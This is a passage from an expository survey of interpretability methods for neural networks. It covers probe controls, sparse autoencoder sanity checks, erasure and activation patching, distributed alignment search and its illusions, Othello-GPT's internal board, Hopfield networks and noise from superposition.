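On ELMo's word embeddings, a large probe was more accurate on random tags (96.3%) than on real ones (93.7%), but the random tags took 302 kilobits to send and the real ones 173. In the next layer, the random tags took 515 kilobits and the real ones 96. When Voita and Titov tried ten probe designs on the embeddings, accuracy made the random tags seem better encoded than the real ones in eight of them, while description length did so in none. They got similar results with a code in which Alice also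 sends the probe's weights. Training with this code removed units that saved fewer bits than they took to send. For the first layer above the embeddings, a probe that began with two hidden layers of 1,000 units kept 55 and 35 of them for the real tags, and 272 and 260 for the random ones.

Like usable information, description length depends on the kind of probe the researcher allows. It also does not show whether the network learned to make the property easy to read.

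### Untrained networks

One way to check a probe's result is to repeat the test on a network with random weights. Voita and Titov randomized all of ELMo's weights above the word embeddings. Probes on this network still identified 95.7% of parts of speech, compared with 97.8% for the trained model and 91.3% for the embeddings alone. Even random layers mix in information about neighbouring words, which a probe can learn to use. The description lengths differed more clearly, at 294 kilobits for the random layers and 192 for the trained ones. For types of phrase, they were 1,081 and 570 kilobits respectively.

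High selectivity is some evidence against memorisation, but it does not show that the layer under study learned anything. In Hewitt and Liang's study, the linear probe reached 96.3% accuracy, with a selectivity of 20.6, on a baseline whose layers for combining words had never been trained. This baseline did keep ELMo's trained word embeddings. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, makes a stronger claim, that high selectivity is a sign that the network genuinely encodes the property.

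Researchers have since applied the same check to sparse autoencoders (SAEs). They commonly score an SAE by having a language model describe the inputs that activate each of its directions, then testing whether the description predicts which other words activate it. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) compares the scores of SAEs trained on the Pythia models, a family of open language models, with those of SAEs trained on copies with random weights. In many settings the scores were similar, and in the largest model, with 6.9 billion weights, they overlapped. Scores fell to about chance only when the researchers gave each word a new random embedding every time it occurred.

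The input may explain part of this. Suppose word embeddings already have the form x = Dz, where z lists a few active features and the columns of D are their directions. A layer that multiplies x by a random matrix W produces Wx = (WD)z, which has the same active features in new directions. An SAE could recover these features even though the layer has learned nothing. Heap and colleagues also found some evidence in small simulations that random networks can make activations look sparser. They did not determine which explanation matters more.

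However, SAE entries from random models tended to respond to one word or a few, whereas those from trained models became less tied to particular words in later layers. Heap and colleagues therefore claim only that a good average score does not show that an SAE has found something a trained model learned, not that SAEs never do.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the SAE instead of the language model. They first tested SAEs on artificial 100-dimensional activations built from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, as in real data, four SAE designs each accounted for about 71% of the variation. But three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true features and the fourth 43%, mainly the most common ones. An SAE can therefore reconstruct activations fairly well without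 recovering most of the features that produced them.

For real activations, from Google's Gemma 2 2B, they compared ordinary SAEs with ones whose directions had to stay close to random starting points. The restricted SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for ordinary ones, and 0.73 against 0.72 on a test of editing facts such as which country a city is in. But the restricted SAEs still had a lot of room to learn, because "close" meant a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 (the dot product of two vectors after scaling both to length 1). Such a direction can still have a similarity of 0.6 with any direction at right angles to its starting point, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Two random directions in a space of 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. SAEs with completely fixed random directions did worse. They accounted for 58% of the variation in one comparison, against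 85% for an ordinary SAE, and scored about 0.6 on editing. Yet their best single entry for a concept sometimes identified it as accurately as an ordinary SAE's, probably because a list of 73,728 entries will include some good matches by chance. An interpretable entry is therefore weak evidence that the network learned a feature, unless it also outperforms baselines like these.

### What the text already gives away

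A network can also score well because its input makes the answer obvious. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, compares a probe with a "floor", the score of a classifier that sees only simple features of the text, such as short sequences of letters or words. The share of the remaining room for improvement that the probe recovers is

U = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

where the ceiling is the best score that the full input allows. For published probes on language models, Garg generally takes the ceiling to be 1.

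Some well-known results hold up. One set of probes learned to tell true statements from false ones using comparisons of numbers, and was then tested on statements about Spanish–English translation. The text classifier scored 0.49, which is chance, while the probes scored 0.97, so U is 0.48 / 0.51 = 0.94. Probes for the locations of places around the world also did much better than the spelling of the places' names allows. The result for one kind of probe for the board in a model trained on Othello moves holds up too.

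Other results look weaker. Probes predicted users' age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from Llama-2-Chat's activations with 94–98% accuracy, but a classifier that saw only the conversations reached 92–98%. The conversations were role-played and written to reveal those attributes. The model may well represent its users, but these accuracies can't show whether it does. Even when a probe beats such a baseline, that rules out only explanations based on the simple features the researcher chose for the baseline.

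### Readable but not needed

A network can encode a property that is useless for its task. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They trained some of the networks only on pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense could not help distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

They then trained probes to tell past from present tense in other sentences. For the simplest network, which adds up the vectors of a sentence's words, the probe scored 82.2%, compared with 82.4% for a version trained on the same number of ordinary pairs. Guessing would give 50%. Probes for whether the subject or the object was singular or plural gave similar results.

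Much of this information came from word vectors pretrained on other text. When the networks started with random word vectors instead, the score for tense in the simplest network fell to about 61%, again whether or not tense had varied in training. To test whether a network would keep pure noise, Ravichander and colleagues trained networks on an artificial task, judging whether two strings began with the same letter. They inserted the letter *c* later in a random half of the strings. Probes detected the *c* well above chance, though less well in networks with fewer units.

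These were small networks from before transformers became standard, each trained for one task. A modern language model has to predict all kinds of text, so it is harder to name a property it never needs. But on any particular task, it could easily encode many properties that don't affect its answer, and a probe can't distinguish them from the ones that do.

### Does one direction work everywhere?

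If a model has a general signal for truth, a probe fitted on one kind of statement should work on others. In 2023 Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark reported that directions separating true from false statements transferred between topics and sentence structures, but other researchers found that probes trained on plain statements failed on negated ones. In 2024 Lennart Bürger and colleagues proposed that models represent truth along two directions, one that works for all statements and another that reverses when a statement is negated.

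Poulis and colleagues found that whether a truth probe works on negated statements depends on the layer. In layers 4 to 10 of Llama 3.1 8B, a probe trained on statements like "The city of Paris is in France" was nearly perfect on such statements, but its AUROC was close to 0 on statements like "The city of Paris is not in Australia". A signal for whether the city and the country belong together would produce this result, because it matches truth in plain statements and reverses it in negated ones. In the middle layers, a probe trained the same way worked on both kinds of statement. Bürger and colleagues had examined layer 12, where the general and the reversing directions were about equally strong. The two dimensions they found seem to be a stage in the computation rather than the model's final representation of truth.

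Difficulty also affects how well a probe transfers. A probe trained on whether exactly two of two listed cities are in a given country scored 0.57 on similar statements about five cities. A probe trained on the five-city statements scored 0.82 on them, so their truth was readable, but not with the first probe. But a probe trained on one-step sums such as "37 + 15 = 52" averaged 0.96 on facts about cities, which a shared quirk of wording seems unlikely to explain.

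Adding the question "Is the following correct?" also changed the probes' directions. For simple facts, probes trained with and without it were almost at right angles. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) likewise reports nearly perpendicular directions for different tasks, and gives this as the reason probes fail to transfer between them. But probes at right angles can still read the same signal. If an activation holds the signal t in two entries, [t, t], the probes [1, 0] and [0, 1] both read it perfectly. Testing a probe on new data is therefore more informative than comparing its direction with another probe's.

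The "truthfulness spectrum hypothesis" of Zhuofan Josh Ying and colleagues (2026) is a plausible summary of these results. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) describes it as the view that models have truth directions ranging from general to domain-specific. This fits both the transfer from sums to cities and the failure on longer lists. However, Poulis and colleagues tested only models with 2 to 9 billion weights, and the balance between general and domain-specific directions may be different in much larger models.

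Truth may be unusually abstract, but context also moves the vectors for ordinary words. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (Hu, Niu and Varma, 2026) compared the activations for about 1,000 words in the prompt "Thinking of the following concept:" with their activations in other prompts, such as ones about the feelings that each word evokes. The vectors for different words moved in different directions, so context does not simply add one fixed vector to all of them. The most important single direction accounted for only 7–15% of the variation in these movements.

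However, the movements followed a pattern. Concrete words varied less in direction than abstract ones, and words with many close neighbours in meaning moved less. The pattern was also partly shared between models. Hu and colleagues predicted how a word would move in one model by averaging the movements of other words in that model, giving more weight to those that had moved like it in a second model. These predictions were better than chance, so the relations between concepts may be more stable than any single concept's vector.

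If context changes an activation from h to h + m, a linear probe's reading changes from w · h to w · h + w · m, so only movement along the probe's direction w affects the reading. The probe can therefore keep working when the activation moves a long way in other directions, but researchers have to check this in each new context.

### What a controlled probe establishes

Suppose a simple probe predicts from one layer of BERT whether the subject of "The man with the children ___ at us" is singular or plural. The result would be convincing only if the probe also worked on words and sentence patterns missing from its training data. It should outperform both a classifier that sees only the nearby words and the same kind of probe on an untrained copy of BERT. A researcher could then reasonably say that training has made the subject's number easy to read at that layer, for sentences like those tested.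 If the probe failed, the number might still be present at another position or in a form that a linear probe can't read.

Even the successful probe might be detecting a closely related category, such as subjects whose verbs end in "-s", and BERT might predict the verb without using that signal.

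## Testing whether the network uses what can be read

To find out whether a network uses a signal that a probe can read, researchers change the signal during a run and check whether the output changes. They can erase the signal, replace it with the signal from another run, or swap only the part of an activation that is thought to represent one variable.

### Erasing a property

*Amnesic Probing* (2020) proposed testing whether a model uses a property by removing it from the activations. A common way of doing this is to repeat a simple projection:

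1. Train a linear probe for the property, and scale its direction w to length 1.
2. Remove the part of each activation that lies along w: h′ = h − (w · h)w
3. Train a new probe on the changed activations, remove its direction too, and continue until linear probes fail.
4. Let the rest of the model run on what is left, and compare its predictions with the original ones.

For example, if h is [3, 1] and w is [0.6, 0.8], the probe's reading is 2.6. After the removal, h′ is [1.44, −1.08] and the reading is 0.

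In one experiment, researchers erased information about parts of speech and passed the result to the layer that predicts words. They found that a high probing score for a property did not mean that the model used that property to predict words.

Harding's two cautions apply here. The removal may damage other properties, so a researcher should also remove the same number of random directions for comparison. It may also leave a nonlinear copy of the property that linear probes can't find. Even if predictions stay the same, other parts of the model may have made up for the loss.

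*Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks* (Lovering and Pavlick, 2022) used erasure in a broader test of whether networks have concepts. Its criteria come from the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who held that concepts apply to things in the world, combine into larger concepts, and cause thought and behaviour. The researchers made 18 kinds of image, each with a made-up name and a different combination of layout, shape and stroke. A "dax", for instance, was a horizontal row of ovals with clean edges. They tested five image networks, each with a linear classifier on top that named the images.

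The networks did well on three tests. They named about 98% of images correctly when pairs of images differed only in a relevant property. Detectors for a property such as "vertical" worked on kinds of image they had not been trained on, with about 75% accuracy in the harder of two settings. Erasing the layout mostly left the shape and stroke readable.

All five networks failed the fourth test, of causation. After the layout is erased, a network should no longer distinguish two kinds of image that differ only in layout. But the classifiers still identified the layout correctly far more often than the one time in three expected from guessing. Lovering and Pavlick suggest that the networks may form a separate signal for a combination, such as "horizontal ovals", and that the classifiers use this signal instead of the one for layout.

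The method could also explain the failure. The main results came from removing a single direction, and removing more directions damaged all the properties. In the three pretrained networks, the naming classifier was added later, so the experiment tested what that classifier used. The experiment is therefore better evidence that readable signals can differ from the ones a network uses than that networks lack concepts with causal effects.

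### Copying an activation from another run

Activation patching replaces an activation with one from a different input. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, explain it with a model that knows where famous landmarks are:

1. Run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and save the activation of one component, such as the attention part of some layer.
2. Run the model on "The Colosseum is in", but put the saved activation in place of that component's own.
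3. Check whether the model now continues with "Paris" instead of "Rome".

If it does, the component probably carries information that matters for recalling the location. The model produced the copied activation itself, so the change is often more natural than erasing information.

However, copying a whole activation also copies everything else that differs between the two runs. The Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum, for example, differ in country, age and material as well as city. If a researcher copies the whole residual stream at the last position after the last layer, the output will always match the other run, however the model arrived at it. To test a claim about one variable, researchers need to copy less of the activation.

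### Swapping a single variable

Suppose a network adds three numbers x, y and z, and we hypothesize that it first computes S = x + y and then adds z. Let the base input be 1, 2, 3 and the source input be 4, 5, 1. If we run the hypothesized algorithm on the base input but take S from the source, it gives 9 + 3 = 12. An algorithm that first computes y + z would give 1 + 6 = 7 if we took that sum from the source instead. Both algorithms give the same output on every input when nothing is swapped, so only an intervention can distinguish them.

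Now suppose that the network's activation is

h = S[0.6, 0.8] + z[−0.8, 0.6]

and that its last layer computes −0.2h₁ + 1.4h₂, which equals S + z. The base activation is [−0.6, 4.2] and the source activation is [4.6, 7.8]. Copying the whole source activation gives 10. Copying only its first entry gives 4.96, and copying only its second gives 11.04. None of these is 12, because S is spread over both entries. Instead, we can swap only what lies along the direction v = [0.6, 0.8]:

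h_new = h_base + (v · h_source − v · h_base)v

The two dot products are 9 and 3, so h_new = [−0.6, 4.2] + 6[0.6, 0.8] = [3, 9]. The last layer turns this into 12, as the proposed algorithm predicts.

In a real network, nobody knows v beforehand. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Atticus Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2023, finds it by training. The researcher chooses an algorithm, a layer and how many directions to use. For many pairs of inputs, the algorithm gives the output that the network should produce after the swap. Training then adjusts the directions, but not the network's weights, to make that output more likely.

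Researchers score the result by its interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, define it as the percentage of swaps after which the network and the algorithm agree:

IIA = (swaps where the network's output = the algorithm's output) / (all swaps tested)

If the IIA is 100%, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network for those swaps, meaning that it correctly predicts the effects of interventions on the network's parts. Lower scores should be compared with a baseline, because in a yes-or-no task the right answer often stays the same after a swap, so an intervention that does nothing could score around 50%.

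Wu and colleagues applied DAS to GPT-2 small, using sentences that mention two people, such as Mary and John, and then break off after words like "John gave a bottle of milk to". The model should continue with "Mary". They looked for a direction that represents whether the repeated name comes first or second in the opening clause. The best direction in the residual stream had an IIA of about 70%. IIA rose from about 11% just before one layer to 69% just after it, mostly because of that layer's attention part. DAS showed that this signal affects which name the model chooses, which a probe could not have shown.

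### Othello-GPT and its board

The best-known test of whether a network uses an internal representation involves the board game Othello. Players take turns placing discs, and each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. A disc can change colour many times, so the list of moves doesn't directly show who owns a square.

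Othello-GPT is a small transformer that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained to continue lists of legal Othello moves, without showing it a board or the rules. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) describes it as having eight layers and learning from 20 million games of random legal moves. Li and colleagues' nonlinear probes read each square as black, white or empty with 88–98% accuracy, but linear probes reached only 76–79%. The gap left open the possibility that the nonlinear probes were computing the board state rather than reading it from the network.

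Li and colleagues therefore chose a change to the board, such as flipping one disc, and altered the activations to match. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the model then predicted moves that were legal on the edited board instead of the real one. For example, suppose it is black's turn and a row contains a black disc, a white disc and an empty square, in that order. Black can play on the empty square because this traps the white disc. If the edit turns the white disc black, the move traps nothing in that row, and the model should stop predicting it unless it traps discs in another line.

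Later in 2023, Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg found that linear probes also work if they read squares as "mine" or "yours", from the point of view of the player to move. Let m be +1 for a disc of the player to move and −1 for an opponent's disc, and let t be +1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. A disc's colour, with +1 for black, is then m × t. If the model has a direction for m, a linear probe can read it. But m equals the colour on black's turns and its opposite on white's, so one fixed direction can't give the colour on both. A nonlinear probe can recover the colour by multiplying m and t. Representing discs as "mine" or "yours" also suits the model's task, because the same rule then finds legal moves for both players.

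Editing the internal board along these linear directions changed the network's moves in the same way. Garg also compared the probes with baselines that don't compute flips. The strongest baseline uses which player placed a disc on each square and how long ago, which is equivalent to the board if discs never changed colour. A probe can beat this baseline only by picking up the effect of flips. The evidence for an internal board was strongest when squares were coded as "mine" and "yours".

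Researchers still disagree about what the model has learned. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* presents the question as a choice between superficial statistics and a continuously maintained board. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes the model as updating its board and then using it to find legal moves. But Jennifer Lin and colleagues titled their 2024 study "OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics". According to Cao and colleagues, that study found a neuron in an early layer that responds to a trapping move and updates the model's record of the discs. Other neurons, mainly in layers 5 and 6, detect particular board patterns that allow a move.

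These findings are compatible because a model can represent the board while using many local rules to update it and to choose moves from it. *MetaOthello* (2026) makes this easier to see by defining Othello-like games in terms of a board, a separate rule that changes it, and another that determines which moves are legal. Evidence that a model uses the board doesn't show that it has either rule in a compact, general form.

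The model's behaviour suggests that it follows the rules well but imperfectly. Garg found that its top prediction was legal in 99.94% of positions. Cao and colleagues measured the total probability it gives to illegal moves, which grew during the game to about 7% near the end. They also distinguished legal from illegal moves with linear probes, but did not test whether the model uses that signal.

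Training data matters too. Keyon Vafa and colleagues found in 2024 that a version trained on championship games could give different predictions for the same board, depending on the moves that led to it. When they replaced even a small fraction of its moves with other legal ones, most of its games became invalid. The version trained on random games didn't have these problems. Random play produces many more unusual positions, which probably makes memorised sequences less useful.

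*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) tested whether models would use the board to learn something new. The researchers trained Othello models further on small sets of randomly generated outputs and checked whether their predictions for other sequences depended on the board. The models nearly always made legal moves in ordinary play, but they did not use the board as a basis for the new tasks. So Othello-GPT encodes the board in the causal sense for predicting moves, a kind of claim that Harding's task-relative criteria allow, but that does not make the board a general model of the game that it can apply to other tasks.

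### Dormant pathways

An intervention can change the output as expected without using the network's normal route. Makelov and colleagues show this with a network that copies a number x. Its three hidden units have the values [x, 0, x], and its output is twice the second unit plus the third. The first unit has no effect on the output. The second could affect it but is always zero, so Makelov and colleagues call it dormant. Only the third passes x to the output.

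With 1 as the base input and 5 as the source, swapping along the third unit gives [1, 0, 5], and the output is 5, as it should be. Swapping along the direction v = [1, 1, 0]/√2, which leaves out the third unit, gives the same output. The dot products with v are 1/√2 for the base and 5/√2 for the source, so the swap adds (4/√2)v = [2, 2, 0]. The result is [3, 2, 1], and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The swap took the difference between the inputs from the first unit and used it to switch on the second, although neither unit normally affects the output.

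Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small, on the sentences about Mary and John. They used DAS on an MLP layer that earlier work had found to contribute little to the task. Swapping along the resulting direction reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%, measured in log-odds, but copying the layer's entire activation slightly increased that preference. When they removed the part of the direction that the MLP's output weights ignore, the reduction from the swap fell to 13.5%. In contrast, swapping along a direction in the residual stream reduced the preference by 140.7%, so the model on average came to prefer the wrong name. The reduction was still 127.5% after they removed that direction's disconnected part.

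Wu and colleagues rejected the word "illusion". The MLP swap changed the model's answer only 4.2% of the time, which they read as a failure to find anything. They also criticised the use of log-odds. By this measure, a swap that lowers the probability of the right name from 50.5% to 50.25% removes about half of the preference, even though the answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues had defended the measure by arguing that several components often contribute to one signal, so three components with an effect of this size could together change the answer.

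Their more fundamental objection was that a good direction can overlap with directions that later weights ignore, because inputs make activations vary along the ignored directions too. In the copying network, they applied the removal test to the third unit, which everyone agrees carries the signal. They calculated that the swap would reduce the output from 5 to 1.8, so the test would wrongly reject this unit.

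That calculation leaves the remaining part of the direction shorter than length 1, so the swap transfers only part of the difference. If we first rescale that part to length 1, as Makelov and colleagues did in their code, the output is 5 for the third unit. But it is also 5 for the supposedly illusory direction, because a network with a single output has only one direction that its output weights don't ignore. The example therefore shows that the rescaled test can be useless in a very small network, but not that it rejects good directions.

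Wu and colleagues are right that overlap with ignored directions is not a fault in itself. Makelov and colleagues note that rotating the axes of the copying network would swap the genuine and illusory directions. In GPT-2, such a rotation would have to mix the activations of different components, so the distinction is less arbitrary there. The most telling evidence comes from copying the whole MLP activation. This transferred everything the layer normally computes about the other sentence, but the model's answer did not move towards that sentence's answer.

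### Any network and any algorithm

DAS usually looks for straight directions, but some features may not be linear. If researchers allow more flexible mappings to find those, a successful swap can stop meaning anything. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that, with no limit on the mapping, any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network that performs the task, under these assumptions:

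- The possible inputs can be listed, as all finite texts can.
- No two inputs produce the same activation at any layer.
- At every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough parts, in a suitable order, to match the steps of the algorithm.

The reason is roughly that each activation identifies the input it came from. An unrestricted mapping can therefore work like a lookup table. It identifies the inputs involved in a swap and maps the result to an activation that produces the answer the algorithm requires. In the addition example, such a mapping could make a network that starts with y + z look as if it starts with x + y. The problem of Searle's wall therefore remains, even though the test now includes interventions.

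The proof doesn't establish that such a mapping can be found by training, so Sutter and colleagues tried it. They used language models from the Pythia family and sentences with two names, like the one about Mary and John. The proposed algorithm had one intermediate variable, the order in which the names occur. Flexible nonlinear mappings reached an IIA of almost 100% even on models with random weights. They also fitted the two smallest models well at some stages of the models' training, although those models never learned the task. With linear mappings on the largest model tested, which has 410 million weights, the IIA roughly followed the model's own ability at the task and approached 100% only by the end of the model's training.

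Sutter and colleagues say they can't formally justify the intuition that favours linear mappings. Researchers who allow only linear mappings may miss a nonlinear variable, but if they allow any mapping, they will find whatever variable they look for. Choosing how complex a probe should be involves the same trade-off.

The nonlinear mapping failed when the names in the test sentences were different from those in the training sentences, which suggests a possible solution to this problem. The mapping had apparently learned how to handle particular names rather than where the model stores their order.

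### Which mappings count

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, respond to this proof by asking what the explanation is for. They hold that a network implements an algorithm only if some one-to-one redescription of the network makes the algorithm a causal abstraction of it. If the aim is only to explain and control one precisely defined behaviour, they are inclined to say that any such redescription is enough. On that view, the proof is partly good news, because it gives a way to control the network in terms of the algorithm's variables.

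They accept, however, that some redescriptions seem wrong. Suppose a device takes in two pairs of pictures and outputs "yes" if both pairs match or neither does, and "no" otherwise. The obvious algorithm checks each pair and then compares the results. A different device might check the first pair but compute the final answer directly from all four pictures. Its first check and its final answer together determine whether the second pair matches, so a one-to-one mapping can translate its states into those of the obvious algorithm. But to change the result of the first check without changing that of the second, a researcher would have to rewrite the rule that computes the final answer rather than just change a stored value.

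Geiger and colleagues argue that the difference matters for predicting what a system will do with new inputs. If a child who succeeds with shapes and faces really checks each pair, the child should also succeed with arrows, as long as they can tell an up arrow from a down arrow. An arbitrary mapping gives no reason to expect this. The mappings that count are therefore those that use the system's own way of working, so that new inputs produce the right values of the same variables. Earlier work on a small network trained on the task with pairs found that no grouping of individual neurons matched the obvious algorithm, but a simple rotation of the activations was enough to produce a match. Geiger and colleagues think this kind of success may justify linear mappings for neural networks, while a different restriction may suit brains.

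This makes the choice of mapping partly empirical. The nonlinear mappings that failed on new names also fail this standard. But a linear mapping that works on new examples can still connect things that the network keeps separate.

Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, demonstrated this with a rule that no competent model of English should follow, in which "is" goes with a man and "are" with a woman. They fitted a slightly extended rotation to Pythia-1B and found a direction for this rule that had strong effects on held-out sentences. The model has one direction that separates men from women and another that pushes the verb towards the plural. A mapping that runs diagonally between the two can turn a difference in gender into a change of verb. Unlike in the copying network, the second direction need not be dormant, since the model may use it whenever it handles plurals.

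They then examined a more plausible variable, the carried 1 in two-digit addition. When Llama 3.1 8B computes 27 + 64 = 91, swapping in "no carry" from 18 + 11 should change the answer to 81. Rotations alone had failed to find such a variable, but the extended mapping found one. To test whether it was genuine, the researchers moved activations to many points in the plane that the mapping had picked out. Sums with and without a carry differed along one line in the plane, but the answer changed as activations moved along a perpendicular line. In the same test on subject-verb agreement, the two lines were not perpendicular, as one would expect if the signal that distinguishes the inputs also drives the output.

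In the final test, erasing the plane lowered Llama's accuracy on addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while erasing random planes left it at about 99.1%. This is strong evidence that Llama does not need the plane to carry the 1, even though a swap inside it can change the answer by exactly ten. It isn't proof, because other components may have compensated.

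## How a network could correct its own errors

The Hopfield network is the clearest example of a neural network that corrects errors. The physicist John Hopfield described it in 1982 as a model of memory. It has N units, each with the value +1 or −1, and a weight between every pair. The network keeps updating its units until nothing changes, whereas a transformer runs through its layers once for each token.

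A stored pattern p is a list of N values, such as the black and white pixels of a picture. The storage rule sets the weight between units i and j to

w_ij = (1/N) Σ p_i p_j

where the sum covers all the stored patterns. Units that have the same value in most patterns get a positive weight, and units that usually differ get a negative one. To update a unit, the network multiplies the value of every other unit by the weight between the two and adds up the results. The unit becomes +1 if the total is positive and −1 if it is negative.

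Suppose a network of six units stores only the pattern [1, 1, 1, −1, −1, −1]. We can leave out the factor 1/N because it doesn't change any signs. If the first unit flips, the state becomes [−1, 1, 1, −1, −1, −1]. The second and third units have positive weights to the first and the value +1, while the last three have negative weights to it and the value −1, so each of the five contributes +1. The total is 5, and the first unit returns to +1. The second unit gets −1 from the first unit and +4 from the others, so it stays at +1.

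Hopfield explained why this works in general with an energy function:

E = −½ Σ w_ij s_i s_j

Here s is the current state, and the sum covers every ordered pair of different units. The energy is −5 for the damaged state and −15 for the stored pattern. Whenever an update flips a unit, the energy falls by twice the size of that unit's total, here 2 × 5 = 10. If the units update one at a time, the network therefore can't return to a state it has left, and it stops at a state where no single flip would lower the energy further. Stored patterns are normally such states, so a slightly damaged pattern returns to the original.

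The six-unit network can also repair two wrong units. But if four are wrong, it settles on [−1, −1, −1, 1, 1, 1], which is the opposite of the stored pattern and has the same energy. The repetition code fails in the same way when too many copies flip.

A network can store only so many patterns, because each one disturbs the others. When a network of N units is in one of P stored random patterns, that pattern gives each unit a total input of about 1 in the right direction. The other patterns add a random amount with a standard deviation (its typical size) of about √(P/N). With 1,000 units and 100 patterns this is 0.32, enough to flip about 0.08% of units. Those units then disturb others. In 1985 Daniel Amit, Hanoch Gutfreund and Haim Sompolinsky calculated that in large networks, memory for random patterns breaks down at about 0.138 patterns per unit, or 138 patterns for 1,000 units. Just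 below this limit, the network settles close to a stored pattern, with a small share of units wrong. Above it, errors cause more errors until the state hardly resembles the pattern.

### Reliable networks from faulty neurons

Redundancy is another way to correct errors. Lynch (2025), in *Multi-Neuron Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Spiking Neural Networks*, studies networks in which any neuron may fail before the run begins and never fire. Concepts consist of simpler concepts, and the network should recognise a concept if enough of its parts are present. Representing each concept with several neurons makes recognition more reliable.

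Suppose any three of four parts are enough to recognise a face, and each neuron fails with probability 0.1. If each part has one neuron and exactly three parts are present, all three neurons have to work, which happens 73% of the time. Now suppose each part has ten neurons, and the neurons for the face fire when they receive at least 21 signals. Three parts provide 30 signals minus any failures, so recognition fails only if ten or more of the 30 neurons fail, which happens about 0.05% of the time. Two parts provide at most 20 signals, so they never trigger recognition by mistake.

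Failures can also happen while a network computes. In 1956 John von Neumann showed that a circuit of unreliable parts can be reliable if it keeps several copies of each signal and takes majority votes, as long as each part fails rarely enough. *Fault-Tolerant Neural Networks from Biological Error Correction Codes*, by Zlokapa, Tan and colleagues, extends this result to neurons whose connections sometimes drop out. But neurons may also add a small random amount to every output, and a majority vote can't remove such continuous noise. To correct this noise, the paper uses a code found in grid cells, which are brain cells that fire in a regular pattern as an animal moves. Different groups of these cells track position at different scales.

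A whole-number version shows why several scales help. A position from 0 to 11 is determined by its remainders after division by 3 and by 4. If we also store the remainders for 5 and 7, any two positions differ in at least three of the four remainders. Position 10 has the remainders 1, 2, 0 and 3. If one of them changes, position 10 still fits best.

Zlokapa and colleagues proved that networks using such a code can compute with an arbitrarily small chance of error if the faults of each neuron stay below a threshold. They estimate that real neurons meet this condition. The number of neurons needed grows only slightly faster than the size of the computation.

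These are proofs that suitable networks exist, and the designer decides where the redundancy goes. They give little reason to expect similar redundancy in a trained language model, which runs on digital hardware that rarely fails. If a language model needs to correct noise, the noise probably comes from how it stores its features.

### How much noise superposition causes

Interference depends on how much the feature directions overlap. The dot product of two random unit vectors in d dimensions is zero on average, with a standard deviation of 1/√d. In 1,000 dimensions that is 0.032. If k features are active, each with the value 1, each inactive feature's reading is a sum of k such overlaps, with a standard deviation of about √(k/d).

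A single overlap of 0.032 is harmless, but there may be very many features. Suppose a layer has 1,000 dimensions and 100,000 features, and counts a feature as present if its reading is above 0.5:

| Active features | Standard deviation of the noise | Expected false activations |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 20 | 0.14 | 20 |
| 40 | 0.20 | 620 |

With ten active features, 0.5 is five standard deviations from zero, and a random reading exceeds it about once in 3.5 million times. With 20, it is only 3.5 standard deviations away, and about half of the features that pass the threshold are false. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 with 20 active features reduces the expected number of false activations to 0.04, but the layer then misses about 0.3 true ones on average.

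Training can change which pairs of features overlap more than others, but it can barely lower the average overlap below that of random directions. For 100,000 directions in 1,000 dimensions, the Welch bound implies that the root-mean-square overlap between pairs is at least 0.0315, compared with 0.0316 for random directions.

The table also describes typical combinations of features. Guaranteeing that every combination works is harder, because the overlaps between features sometimes add up instead of cancelling. According to Shi and colleagues, a single linear map that reads back every combination needs a number of dimensions nearly proportional to the square of the number of active features. Sparse optimization, a more elaborate method, can work with a number roughly proportional to the number of active features.

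### How the noise grows

Interference gets worse if several layers compute with noisy features. Suppose each layer reads all 100,000 features, noise included, and writes them out again along new random directions. With ten active features, the noise in each reading starts at 0.1. Each later layer adds up small contributions from all 100,000 noisy features, which multiplies the noise by about √(100,000 / 1,000) = 10. The noise reaches about 1 at the next layer, and the features soon become unreadable.

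A layer can prevent this by resetting each reading x to a normal value before passing it on. Two neurons with a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, are enough for one feature:

g(x) = 2 × ReLU(x − 0.25) − 2 × ReLU(x − 0.75)

This turns any reading up to 0.25 into 0 and any reading from 0.75 upwards into 1. It moves readings in between away from 0.5, for instance from 0.4 to 0.3. This corrects noise in the same sense as the repetition code, with 0 and 1 as the valid values. It would damage a feature whose value is meant to vary continuously, because a true value of 0.2 would become 0.

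Resetting also fails if there is too much noise, because errors then produce more errors, as in an overfull Hopfield network. If 20 active features produce 20 false ones and the layer writes all of them at full strength, the next layer has about 40 active features and adds 620 false ones. The layer after that adds about 27,000.

Real transformers need less error correction than this. The residual stream carries a feature forward without rewriting it, so noise accumulates when layers compute new features from noisy old ones, not simply because a model has many layers.

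### Computing in superposition

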